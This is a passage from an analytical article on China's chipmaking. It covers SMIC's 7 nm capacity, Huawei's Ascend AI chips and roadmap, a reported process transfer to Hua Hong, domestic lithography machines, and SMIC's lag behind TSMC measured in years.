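Yang attributes the choice of method to export controls. He says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that bond single dies to a wafer, while machines that bond two wafers, such as those made by the Austrian company EVG, are easier to get. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech also supply bonding equipment.

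Huawei expects its prime cores to rise from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029. It has tested the 2026 and 2027 chips, but the later ones exist only as designs. It also predicts a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. However, AMD's stacked chip of 2026 is already denser than anything on Huawei's plan for that year, by Huawei's own method of counting.

### AI chips from two foundries

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors on N+2, according to Design & Reuse, but TSMC made some of the dies in them. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. TSMC had been making a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. The newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so these would be enough for about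 a million 910Cs.

Sales of Ascend chips are therefore a poor guide to what SMIC can make, at least until the stock runs out. The phone chips are different, because SMIC made every processor sold after 2023 that TechInsights identified as N+2 or N+3.

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 still range from Sankar's 20,000 wafers a month to SemiAnalysis' 45,000, and SMIC's published accounts don't show which is closer. TrendForce notes that revenue rose 27% to a record $8.03 billion in 2024, but that figure covers all of SMIC's factories.

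Even the lower capacity estimate is large compared with the US government's estimate of Huawei's output. Jeffrey Kessler, who had replaced Estevez as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs made by SMIC, with 80 dies on a wafer and the reported yield of about 40%, they would need:

200,000 × 2 / (80 × 0.40) = 12,500 wafers a year

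That is about 1,000 a month, or 7% of the 15,000 that Sankar estimated Huawei was taking. At least one of the numbers could be wrong, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. But something other than wafers may also have limited production. SemiAnalysis pointed to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, which the US restricted in December 2024.

N+3 is unlikely to help soon. If half of all 140 mm² phone chips made on N+3 were free of defects, fewer than 4% of dies the size of the 910C's would be defect-free under the Poisson model. This explains why TechInsights considers N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips. Huawei's plans are also cautious. Tingbo He lists the Ascend 950 for 2026 with established packaging methods, and TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that LogicFolding will reach AI chips only with the Ascend 990,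 around 2030.

### The reported transfer to Hua Hong

Another Chinese foundry, the Hua Hong group's HLMC, may soon make 7 nm chips. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC because the Chinese government told it to. They give no source for this and don't say whether HLMC has started production.

A licence would save HLMC years of experiments, since SMIC could pass on the sequence of steps, the design rules and the settings that work. HLMC would still need its own immersion scanners and enough deposition and etching equipment for multipatterning, and its engineers would have to learn to run the process at a good yield. SMIC itself had most of the equipment for complex 7 nm chips in 2021 but took about two more years to sell a phone processor.

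If the transfer succeeds, measures aimed only at SMIC will matter less. STEEL Team and colleagues think a successful transfer could benefit Chinese AI chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, which now compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

### Chinese lithography machines

No chip factory was using a Chinese-made scanner for mass production in 2023. Reports since then have described progress at different stages, which are easy to confuse. A toolmaker first builds a prototype, then a chip factory tests it, and the factory relies on it for chips it sells only after months or years of adjustment.

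The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by The Information that China had mostly home-grown machines of this kind, and that a state-backed organisation in Shanghai had brought together the teams developing them. By September 2026, China was "said to have begun mass production" of the machines, according to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026).

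Mass production here means building scanners, not using them to make chips. None of these reports gives the scanners' overlay, so it is unclear whether they are accurate enough for multipatterning at 7 nm. Samirul Ariff Othman, an economist quoted by Lee, says the question is now whether China can build the scanners reliably and get competitive yields from them.

EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That is within the range Triolo predicted in 2024, although he was forecasting high-volume production. Earlier rumours were far too optimistic, including one that trial production of Chinese EUV machines would begin in the third quarter of 2025.

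Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in October 2026 that China still relied on DUV while its researchers developed EUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). He called EUV essential for advanced chips and presented LogicFolding as a way to compensate for not having it. ChinaTechNews is a minor site, but the remarks are consistent with the teardowns.

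### The gap with TSMC in years

One way to measure SMIC's lag is to take its densest process on sale at the end of a year, find the TSMC process closest in density, and count the years since TSMC began volume production of that process.

| End of | SMIC's densest process on sale | Closest TSMC process | TSMC's first year of volume production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28 nm | 28 nm | 2011 | 7 years |
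| 2023 | N+2 | First 7 nm process | 2018 | 5 years |
| 2026 | N+3 | N6 | 2020 | 6 years |

The gap shrinks whenever SMIC introduces a process and then grows by a year every year until the next one, so the choice of dates matters. Starting the comparison in 2018 makes SMIC's later progress look better than it was, because SMIC began selling 14 nm chips in 2019. TSMC's comparable 16 nm process dates from 2015, so the gap was four years at the end of 2019. It was also four years at the end of 2022, when SMIC's first 7 nm chips were on sale.

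The method also favours SMIC by ignoring speed, power, yield and volume, and it leaves out stacking, which TSMC's customers use too. Even so, it shows that SMIC stopped catching up once it reached 7 nm. SMIC took more than two years to move from N+2 to N+3 and increased density by 22%. TSMC took about two years to move from 7 nm to 5 nm, using EUV, and increased density by about 50%.
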